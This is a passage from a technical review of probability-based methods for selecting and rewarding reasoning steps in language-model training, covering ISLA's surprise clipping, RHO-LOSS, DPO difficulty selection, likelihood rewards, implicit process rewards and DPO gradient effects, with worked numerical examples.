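|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 30% | 17% |
| Surprise capped at 2 | 11% | 1.4% |

With 16 completions, about one in nine of these steps still outranks the good one after clipping. Using 64 completions removes most of these remaining errors.

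### The cutoff rule

Zhao and colleagues set the cap from the data. They sort the steps by average log-probability and plot the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of steps at or below each value. The curve is nearly flat in the tail, where there are few steps, and gets steeper as steps become more common. The cutoff τ is the lowest value at which the slope exceeds five times the median slope.

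With equal intervals, the slope is proportional to the share of steps in each interval. Here is an invented distribution:

| Average log-probability | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| −8 to −7 | 0.1% |
| −7 to −6 | 0.2% |
| −6 to −5 | 0.3% |
| −5 to −4 | 0.6% |
| −4 to −3 | 0.8% |
| −3 to −2 | 3% |
| −2 to −1 | 20% |
| −1 to 0 | 75% |

The median share is 0.7%, and five times that is 3.5%. The first interval with a share above 3.5% starts at −2, so τ is −2 and surprise is capped at 2. The cap affects 5% of the steps.

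The steps that the rule is meant to control can also move its cutoff. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 steps also has four even stranger ones, one in each interval between −12 and −8. The median share falls to 0.25% and the threshold to 1.25%, so the cutoff moves to −3. The garbled step in the earlier example would then score 0.375, almost as much as the good step. A cutoff set at a fixed percentile, such as one that caps the most surprising 5% of steps, would barely move. Zhao and colleagues don't specify the intervals they used to measure the slope, and different intervals could also move the cutoff.

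The paper's final formula contains a sign error:

$$\text{Score}(s_i) = \text{ReAcc}(s_i) \times \text{clip}\left(-\overline{\log p}(s_i),\ \tau,\ 0\right)$$

Surprise is positive and τ is negative, so clipping surprise to the range from τ to 0 always gives 0. Every step would then have a score of zero. The evident intention is to clip the log-probability to that range and then reverse its sign, which is the same as capping surprise at −τ:

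$$\text{Score}(s_i) = \text{ReAcc}(s_i) \times \min\left(-\overline{\log p}(s_i),\ -\tau\right)$$

Clipping doesn't remove garbled steps. A garbled step with a surprise of 5 gets the maximum surprise value, as does a difficult but valuable step at the cap, so only relative accuracy separates their scores. If the garbled step stays in the selection, it becomes the preferred step of its pair, and training makes the model more likely to write it. Other methods keep garbled steps but reduce the weight of their unlikely tokens in the training loss.

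### Other reasons a step can be surprising

A step can have a high surprise because it is short, even if it is neither difficult nor garbled. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that short steps get a low average log-probability because the first token of a step is usually hard to predict. In one of their examples, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." has a surprise of 2.15, or 1.51 without its first token. A 67-token step with a similar opening has a surprise of only 0.41, because the later tokens outweigh the first.

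Wang and colleagues found that the opposite selection rule, which keeps the most predictable solutions, favours those with long steps. ISLA's surprise term should therefore favour short steps, including brief remarks that contain no mathematics. With a cap of 2, the example above would receive the full surprise value even though its text is well formed. Relative accuracy should exclude most such remarks, but chance gains in accuracy help them, as they help garbled steps.

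Wang and colleagues propose leaving out the first token of each step when computing the average. A second version uses linear regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens affects a solution's score, then subtracts that effect. They report average accuracy gains of 6.28% and 9.08% over an earlier method for selecting predictable solutions. ISLA could adopt either correction, but Wang and colleagues tested them with the opposite selection rule, so their results don't show how much ISLA would benefit.

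Authorship also affects how unlikely the model finds a step. The earlier comparison in *RealMath-Eval* found human steps less predictable than model-written ones. Rewriting the human solutions in a different style didn't close the gap, and their average likelihood score under one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.11 to 0.06. In a dataset that mixes human and model-written gold solutions, a surprise score would therefore tend to favour the human ones, whatever their difficulty.

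However, many hallucinations aren't surprising. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) tested perplexity as a hallucination detector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random truthful one, was 61% to 63%. Guessing would give 50%, and a detector trained on the model's internal activity reached 85% to 86%. A cap on surprise therefore doesn't exclude most fluent false statements.

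By contrast, *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) treats the model's least confident steps as unreliable. When a sampled solution is correct, the method removes a fixed share of those steps from the training signal. This can be consistent with ISLA because the steps come from different sources. An unlikely step may be a mistake made during sampling if the model generated it, or something the model has yet to learn if it comes from a reference solution.

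*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses surprise to decide where in a solution to try another approach. It adds up the surprise of a step's tokens and divides by the step's position, which favours early steps. This avoids much of the risk in ISLA, since a garbled step would be a place to start again instead of text to imitate.

### ISLA's results

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The selection methods kept 20% of the preferred text, measured in tokens, for the smallest model and 12% for the other two:

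| Training data | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 40.3 | 48.6 |
| Whole-solution DPO | 33.0 | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| All steps | 38.4 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| Random steps | 37.7 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Lowest average log-probability | 36.6 | 44.8 | 52.9 |
| Highest relative accuracy | 38.8 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| ISLA | 39.2 | 46.1 | 55.0 |

ISLA had the best average at every model size. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it beat random selection by 3.0 points and training on all steps by 1.3. Much of the smallest model's jump from 3.2% probably came from learning how to present an answer, since it started so far below the 3-billion-parameter model.

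Most of the benefit seems to come from relative accuracy. Adding surprise raised the average score by 0.4 points for the smallest model, 1.1 for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest. The gains varied by benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter model, ISLA scored 2.2 points higher than relative accuracy alone on Minerva Math but 2.0 points lower on MATH500, where the standard error of a single score is about 2 points.

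The agreement across sizes is also weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. Qwen2.5-7B was the reference model for selecting data at every size, so a quirk in its selection could affect all three results. The smaller models also trained on steps that a larger model assigned low probability to, and they might have assigned low probability to different steps.

Choosing steps by low log-probability alone beat random selection by 2.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.9 at 7 billion, but did 1.1 points worse at 1.5 billion. It did worse than training on all steps at every size. Zhao and colleagues say this selection often includes hallucinated or structurally invalid steps, but it did not cause a collapse.

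One explanation is that garbled steps were too rare to fill the selection. If 0.5% of steps were garbled and all of them ranked in the top 12%, they would form only about 4% of the training set, though that is about eight times their original share.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of steps selected for training the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was highest with 6,000 steps and slightly lower with 8,000. They suggest that harder or noisier steps may have caused the decline. This is plausible because a larger selection includes steps with lower scores, which a smaller chance gain is enough to reach. But a slight drop at one model size is weak evidence of a real peak.

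Another comparison used two PRMs trained on PRM800K to choose the 6,000 highest-scoring gold steps. The resulting 7-billion-parameter models averaged 54.1 and 53.8, below ISLA's 55.0 but above random selection. A PRM gives high scores to steps that look correct, and many of these may be easy. The PRMs may have beaten random selection because some gold steps were wrong, or because they gave higher scores to clearer or more complete steps.

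The paper has no run of ISLA without clipping, so the results don't establish that clipping improved training. The log-probability-only selection can't replace that run, because it also leaves out relative accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also don't count how many of the steps beyond the cutoff are noisy. Some of those steps could be short remarks with unusual openings, or difficult steps that the model needs. Reading a random sample of 200 of them would estimate the garbled share to within about 7 percentage points, and an unclipped run with the same number of steps would measure the effect of clipping.

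### Noisy labels and RHO-LOSS

Researchers knew the danger of training on the examples that are hardest for a model before step-level training existed. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, studied it mainly in image classification. At each training step, they drew a large batch of examples and trained on the top-scoring tenth. One common score was the training loss, which is high when the model gives the supplied label a low probability.

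On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, selection by loss worked well until the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels:

| Selection method | Final accuracy, original labels | Final accuracy, 10% of labels corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% |
| Uniform sampling | 87% | 85% |
| RHO-LOSS | 91% | 91% |

Wrong labels have high losses, so selecting by loss picked up far more of them than uniform sampling did. With 10% of the labels corrupted and only a tenth of each batch selected, wrong labels could make up most of the training data. This may be why the damage was much greater than in ISLA's log-probability experiment, where the extreme steps were reportedly few.

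RHO-LOSS subtracts the loss of a second model, trained on separate holdout data, from that of the model in training:

$$\text{Reducible loss} = L[y \mid x;\ \mathcal{D}_t] - L[y \mid x;\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{D}_t$ the data used in training so far and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}$ the holdout data. The second term estimates how much of the loss would remain after learning from other examples. With invented losses, the score works like this:

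| Image | Current loss | Loss under the holdout model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Difficult but learnable | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

A similar score for reasoning steps would subtract a step's surprise under a model trained on trusted solutions. The string 36 − ) } = would have high surprise under both models, so its score would be low, while a sound but unfamiliar technique could score high. ISLA's cap can't separate the two because it treats all steps beyond the cutoff alike.

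The second model can be small. Mindermann and colleagues found that one with 21 times fewer parameters still sped up training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, don't use a second model. They compute a language model's loss on each example with and without trusted examples in the prompt, and give more weight to examples whose loss falls most when the trusted examples are included. They report that this improves both DPO and ordinary fine-tuning, but that it has limitations when the model generates its own training data and changes rapidly. For step pairs, the method would also need trusted examples free of the noise it is supposed to detect.

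### Difficult preference pairs

Difficult examples can hurt DPO even when their labels are correct. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of whole responses to general instructions. They trained DPO models on half of the data and measured the loss on the other half, over three random splits. A pair counted as difficult if its average loss was high. Unlike ISLA's surprise, which depends only on the probability of the preferred response, this loss depends on how well a trained model separates the two responses.

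Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs. When trained on the easiest half of one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 28.9% against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 12.5% under ordinary DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. The gains in length-adjusted win rate were 12.0 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively.

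To test whether wrong labels caused the decline in performance, they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, but performance still declined. This rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but a substantial minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. When they instead reversed only the labels that a reward model selected, the two win rates rose by just 0.6 and 0.4 points. Together, the tests suggest that label noise wasn't the main problem, provided that the reward model could recognize the wrong labels.

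Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs exceeded the model's capacity. Across three model sizes, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own. ISLA uses one model to select data for three sizes, which may therefore worsen its results, although Gao and colleagues tested a smaller model ranking data for a larger one, not the reverse.

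Results on difficult pairs conflict. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports the best results from training on the roughly 10% to 15% of pairs with the smallest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The model barely separates the two responses in these pairs, whereas a high loss in the Selective DPO study can also mean that the model strongly prefers the wrong response.

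Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO for pairs whose responses have clearly different quality ratings, and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response alone for close pairs. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MixDPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. But it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, another test of general instructions, scoring 16.6% to DPO's 20.4%.

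Applied to step data, MixDPO's ordinary fine-tuning on the gold step would avoid training against the model's rejected step when that step is correct. It would still teach the model to write garbled gold steps.

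## Other scores built on model probability

ISLA's score fails when a few very unlikely tokens outweigh all the others. Other methods use model probability to reward reasoning, score steps and decide where to try an alternative step. Extreme tokens can distort these methods too, and all of them can miss text that is fluent but false.

### The probability of the reference answer

Measuring relative accuracy takes many completions per step. A cheaper way to judge reasoning is to measure how probable it makes the reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model samples several solutions to a problem and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their method, VeriFree, has three steps:

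1. The model writes its reasoning and stops just before the answer.
2. The program appends the reference answer.
3. The model computes the probability of that answer, given the problem $x$ and the reasoning $z$.

$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The usual method samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that, after some reasoning about the baker, the model would give the correct answer, 4, with probability 0.6. The usual method then gives a reward of 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average reward is the same if only one string counts as correct, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

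A probability reward gives "four bags" no credit when the reference is "4", even if both are correct. *Checking the Checkers* lists this as a general weakness of probability rewards. Zhou and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they added equivalent answers to MATH problems, but answers in other subjects may vary more in wording.

Appending the answer can also create a malformed sequence. A tokenizer may encode the closing bracket of an answer tag differently depending on the next character, so cutting after the bracket can produce tokens the model wouldn't have written. Training was unstable with this cut, and Zhou and colleagues moved it to just before the bracket.

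VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate verifier model gave 65.9%. The two methods were within half a point of each other for two smaller models.

VeriFree's reward depends on the reasoning only through how likely it makes the answer. A remark about rye flour doesn't lower the reward if the answer, 4, remains just as likely, so VeriFree can miss irrelevant text, as Monte Carlo labels do.

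### Taking the logarithm

A long answer has a probability close to zero even after good reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. Using the log-probability as the reward avoids the problem, because a rise in probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001 then increases the reward as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

But the logarithm also gives great weight to solutions that go badly wrong. Suppose the model samples four solutions, one of which drifts into gibberish. Training compares each reward with the average of the other three, and the difference is the solution's advantage:

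| Solution | Probability of the answer | Advantage, probability reward | Advantage, log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.40 | 3.93 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.27 | 3.77 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.13 | 3.59 |
| D (gibberish) | 0.00001 | −0.80 | −11.28 |

A's advantage is three times C's with the probability reward, but only 9% larger than C's with the log-probability reward, so the gibberish leaves the three good solutions with nearly equal advantages. This is less harmful than ISLA's failure, because training still makes the gibberish less likely.

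Another objection from Zhou and colleagues is that methods with log-probability rewards also train the model directly to write the reference answer, with full weight regardless of the preceding reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference answer is 6, the model learns to write 6 after an argument for 7. VeriFree weights this part of the training by the answer's probability, so it has little effect when the reasoning leads to a different answer. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the mismatch could encourage poor reasoning.

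### Averaging the token probabilities

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, reward the mean probability of the answer's tokens. They first considered the normalized product, or geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average log-probability, but rejected it because one unlikely token, such as the first word of a synonym, changed the reward too much. In their example, two of three tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the third from 0.01 to 0.05 lifts the geometric mean from 0.18 to 0.32, but the arithmetic mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

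For a ten-token answer, the three formulas give:

| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

A single unlikely token lowers the arithmetic mean only modestly. This is appropriate when the token is a synonym, but not when it is the only token that matters. For example, if every token in the five-token answer "The baker fills 4 bags" has probability 0.9, and faulty reasoning cuts the probability of the 4 to 0.001, the mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.72.

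RLPR partly corrects for this by subtracting $r'$, the mean probability of the same answer without any reasoning:

$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}(r - r',\ 0,\ 1)$$

If the model gives the 4 a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, $r'$ is 0.76. The good reasoning then gets a reward of 0.14 and the faulty reasoning gets 0. Clipping at zero also gives gibberish the same reward as an ordinary mistake, so an extreme case can't dominate.

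Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version and tested it on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and Minerva, a set of quantitative ones:

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| RLPR | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| RLPR without subtracting $r'$ | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| RLPR with sequence likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Training with sequence likelihood made the model worse. VeriFree also uses sequence likelihood, but it scored 47.6% and 49.0% in the same tests. It leaves out long answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

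The mean-probability reward was also compared with human judgments of eight responses to each of 50 general prompts. It had an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a trained verifier model and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. This is strong performance on a small sample, but the reward uses the reference answer, so the result doesn't show that a model's probabilities can expose an error when no reference is available.

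### A comparison of the three rewards

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues tested these rewards on a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters (*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, 2026). They used two datasets with short, checkable answers (MATH and DeepScaleR) and two with long answers that no program can check (NuminaProof, a set of proofs, and Alpaca, a set of general instructions).

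The table shows accuracy on the checkable datasets. The first figure in each cell is for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and the second is for sampling at temperature 1:

| Model and dataset | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-probability | Probability | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 |
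| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 37.9 / 25.8 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 |

With greedy decoding, the three probability-based rewards perform similarly, and log-probability beats the right-or-wrong reward in three of the four cases. With sampling, log-probability falls 7 to 11 points behind plain probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that log-probability training teaches the model to avoid being confidently wrong, so the model gives some probability to every plausible answer. Sampling sometimes picks one of the alternatives that greedy decoding ignores.

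The same habit gives log-probability training an advantage on perplexity. For Llama on MATH, the reference answers had a perplexity of 2.2 after log-probability training, 7.1 after probability training and 13.9 after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

Plain probability gave almost no signal as a reward on long answers. Before training, Llama's average log-probability per token on the NuminaProof answers was −1.29, so a 100-token answer would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. Perplexity stayed at 3.62 with the probability reward, but fell to 3.04 with log-probability and 3.05 with mean token probability.

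Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. The long-answer results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because perplexity is calculated from the same log-probability that the method rewards. The reasoning also shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning reached the same perplexity of 3.04, so the model had learned to predict proofs without reasoning its way to them. A penalty on short reasoning preserved the length but made the results worse.

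These findings are compatible with using the mean, as RLPR does. Mean token probability nearly matched log-probability on long answers and beat it by 3 to 4 points on short answers when they were sampled. Yu and colleagues also evaluated their RLPR models by sampling, at temperature 1. Plain probability, the product of the token probabilities, did even better on short answers, which suggests that the product becomes a problem mainly as answers get longer.

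### Branching where confidence is low

Low probability can also mark a place to try something else. CGPO, the method in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, builds a preference pair at the least confident token of a sampled solution:

1. It finds the token to which the model gave the lowest probability.
2. It takes the eight most likely tokens at that position.
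3. A reward model scores each of the eight. The best starts the preferred continuation and the worst starts the rejected one.
4. The model continues both until its confidence drops below a threshold or the solution ends.

The CGPO paper supports branching at the least confident token with a check of 200 wrong solutions, 100 from each of two models. GPT-5 located the first error in each solution. That error came after the least confident token in 78 cases for one model and 72 for the other. The paper takes this 75% as evidence that models show confusion before they make mistakes.

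The figure has no baseline, however. If first errors typically occurred three-quarters of the way through a solution, a randomly chosen token would also precede the error about 75% of the time. In the quarter of cases where the error comes first, both continuations may start from a wrong number.

Many of the least confident tokens also seem to be choices of wording. Conjunctions made up 9.2% of them but 4.0% of all tokens, while numbers made up almost the same share of both groups (18.0% and 17.5%).

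Averaged over seven models, CGPO still raised accuracy from 83.7% to 85.8% on GSM8K and from 57.3% to 58.5% on MATH. Step-DPO, trained on the same number of pairs, reached 84.5% and 57.9%. CGPO also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two programming benchmarks by 0.7 and 0.9 points.

CGPO mostly avoids ISLA's problem because it uses low probability only to choose where to branch, not which text to imitate. Each continuation starts with one of the top eight tokens, so a stray bracket that ranks lower can't start either one. If a poor token does rank in the top eight, the reward model makes it unlikely that the preferred continuation will start with it.

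An experiment without the reward model shows how much the second safeguard contributes. It used the most likely of the eight tokens for the preferred continuation and the least likely for the rejected one:

| Version | MetaMath-Llama-8B, GSM8K | MetaMath-Llama-8B, MATH | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.8% | 39.3% | 87.9% | 54.2% |
| CGPO without a reward model | 83.8% | 39.5% | 88.9% | 54.4% |
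| CGPO | 86.4% | 40.7% | 89.8% | 55.0% |

Probability alone produced about half of the gain on GSM8K but only 0.2 points on MATH, so most of the benefit on harder problems came from an outside judgment of quality.

The paper's equation ends the shared beginning just before the lowest-confidence token, but its algorithm listing includes that token. If the software follows the listing, a token sampled by accident, such as a stray bracket, would remain at the start of both continuations.

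### Comparing a trained model with its reference

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the log-ratio from the DPO loss to score steps. They train a model on whole solutions labelled only by their final answers, then calculate an implicit process reward for each step:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

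Here $y_i$ is a token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, including the problem. A positive reward means that training made the step more likely.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the rewards up to a given step, added together, equal a kind of average over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} r_k = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

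In this formula, $r(y)$ is the reward of a complete solution. The proof works because the exponential turns the reward back into a ratio of probabilities, and the part of that ratio for the unwritten steps averages exactly 1 under the reference model. This holds for any two models, even if one is badly trained. The result therefore guarantees that step rewards agree with the model's scores for whole solutions, but not that either is correct.

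Yuan and colleagues also show that this average lies between the soft and hard Monte Carlo values, and they expect this to reduce the noise of both. Where it lies between them depends on β. Suppose a right solution has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model recovers from the wrong step 36 − 20 = 26 in 10% of its completions. The soft value is then 0.1 and the hard value is 1. With β at 0.05, the setting they used, the formula gives 0.88, so on this scale the implicit reward would overrate a wrong step almost as much as a hard label does.

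The ratio does remove one bias of ISLA's score, because a token that both models find equally unlikely scores zero. But ratios of tiny probabilities are unstable, as these invented values for the token after "36 − 20 =" show:

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 26 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |
| Stray bracket | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 2.30 |

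The model almost never writes the bracket in either case, yet the bracket scores far higher than the right answer. Such tokens are rare in the training data, so changes in their probability may be largely accidental.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, measured how much damage extreme log-ratios do in a related method. They reward a whole solution by the log-probability of the reference answer, then divide the credit among its tokens. Each token's share depends on a log-ratio between the current model, which sees the correct answer in its prompt, and the reference model, which doesn't. They tested two safeguards. One clips extreme values, and the other prevents a token's adjustment from reversing the direction of the update:

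| Version | Mathematics and science | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution reward only | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| With token credit | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| With token credit and clipping | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| With token credit and fixed direction | 32.3% | 35.1% |
| With all three | 34.0% | 37.0% |

Without safeguards, token credit lowered the general score by 2 points and made training unstable, although clipping affected fewer than 5% of tokens. Adding clipping to the version with fixed direction raised the two averages by 1.7 and 2.0 points. The ISLA experiments lack this kind of comparison. The full method's overall gain in mathematics and science is less certain, because more than half of it comes from a 10-point rise on one of the seven benchmarks.

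Yuan and colleagues tested implicit rewards by using them to choose among sampled solutions to MATH problems. The rewards did better than a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels, and adding such labels to the training did not improve them further. Collecting the labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training on final answers alone.

Success at choosing solutions is weak evidence that a score can find wrong steps, since the Qwen team's three PRMs ranked in opposite orders on the two tasks. Testing a score on ProcessBench would also require a cutoff between correct and incorrect steps. For PRMs with numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on GSM8K problems. Implicit rewards add up over tokens, so a cutoff chosen on short grade-school steps may not suit long Olympiad ones.

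### False steps that look likely

Clipping and averaging limit the influence of improbable text, but models assign high probability to many false steps. Once a solution contains the error 36 − 20 = 26, a competent model should assign a high probability to the next step, 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5. Surrounding text can also make a false statement more probable than the true one, even when the model can state the fact correctly in other contexts.

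In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in long solutions, where plausible and coherent steps hide an earlier error. They had Claude 4.5 label every sentence in thousands of solutions by three models, and people checked a sample. Claude labeled 39% of the Llama model's sentences as hallucinated, 36% of the Qwen model's and 14% of the DeepSeek model's. For Llama, the reasoning as a whole was wrong at 59% of sentences, so many sentences that introduced no new error still depended on an earlier one.

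Filtering out unlikely text would remove few hallucinated sentences. In the *Reasoning Denoiser* test on TruthfulQA, perplexity had an AUROC of about 0.62. At that AUROC, if the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal variance, a filter that discards 5% of the true statements removes only about 11% of the false ones. Applied to 1,000 sentences of which 360 are hallucinated, it would remove about 40 hallucinated sentences and 32 sound ones, lowering the hallucinated share from 36% to 34%.

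A model's internal activity contains more information than its output probabilities. Lu, Pan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activity that each sentence produced. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 for Llama, 0.87 for Qwen and 0.93 for DeepSeek. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.87 would catch 48% of hallucinated sentences while wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison between the probes and perplexity is only approximate.

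The probes were weakest early in a solution, where detection matters most because later steps may build on the errors. At a fixed cutoff, they caught about a third of the hallucinated sentences in the first third of Llama's solutions and more than 80% in the last third.

Rewarding likely text would make fluent errors worse. Some methods use a model's own certainty as the reward, without a reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that feedback becomes easier to exploit and more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. If a model is wrongly confident that February 2024 had 28 days, rewarding certainty makes it more confident. Scoring the step with a second model helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistake.

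## What bad text does to the training update

ISLA's cap limits a garbled step's selection score, but it doesn't limit the step's effect on the model once its pair enters the training set. That effect depends on the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change to the model's parameters.

### The gradient of the step-level DPO loss

If $m$ is the margin defined earlier, the step-level DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Only the $\pi_\theta$ terms in the margin depend on the parameters. With the problem and earlier steps left out of the notation, the chain rule then gives:

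$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_l)\right]$$

Training moves against this gradient, and so pushes the probability of the preferred step up and that of the rejected step down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It starts at 0.5, approaches 0 as the model shifts toward the preferred step, and approaches 1 if the model shifts toward the rejected one. In the earlier baker example, training raised the margin $m$ to 0.73, which lowered the factor to 0.33. At a margin of −0.73, the factor would be 0.67.

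A mislabelled pair can therefore gain influence as the model improves. If 26 is wrongly preferred to 16 in one pair, while training on the other pairs improves the model's subtraction, the bad pair's margin turns negative and its factor grows. Losses designed for flipped labels are meant to limit this growth.

The factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, however likely the model initially was to write either step. This holds whether it would write the rejected step once in 30 attempts or once in 70 million.

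### Why unlikely tokens produce large gradients

The effect of bad text is easiest to see on one token. The model gives each possible token $j$ a score $z_j$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_j$. For the token $y$ in the training text:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } j = y\\ -p_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

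Suppose the model has only four possible tokens after "36 − 20 =":

| Token in the training text | Probability | 1 − p | Length of the gradient vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 26 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| 18 | 0.049 | 0.951 | 1.31 |
| Stray bracket | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.35 |

The gradient for the bracket token is 11 times as long as the gradient for the token "16". No token's gradient can be longer than √2, or about 1.41. Unlikely tokens dominate the update because well-predicted tokens contribute so little.

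Broken text contains several unlikely tokens. As a rough measure, the sum of 1 − p over the five tokens of each candidate in the first section is 0.47 for the correct step, 1.32 for the wrong one and 3.29 for `36 − ) } =`. But on a single token, the gradient of a useful mistake (1.31) is almost as large as that of a stray bracket (1.35), so we can't distinguish them by gradient size.

### When the rejected step is garbage

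The model learns little from a pair that rejects garbage, and training can reduce the loss without making the preferred step more likely, as with the broken string earlier. Once that string is 100 times less likely, the gradient's scaling factor has also fallen from 0.50 to 0.14, so the pair pushes the preferred step up only about a quarter as strongly as before.

Such a pair can also do harm because, under softmax, pushing down one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect.

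Take a model that usually gets the baker's subtraction wrong. Suppose the rejected step has a stray bracket after "36 − 20 =", while the preferred step uses different wording and never reaches that point. A gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, has these effects:

| Next token | Before | After pushing down the bracket | After pushing down 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
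| 16 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.119 |
| Stray bracket | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

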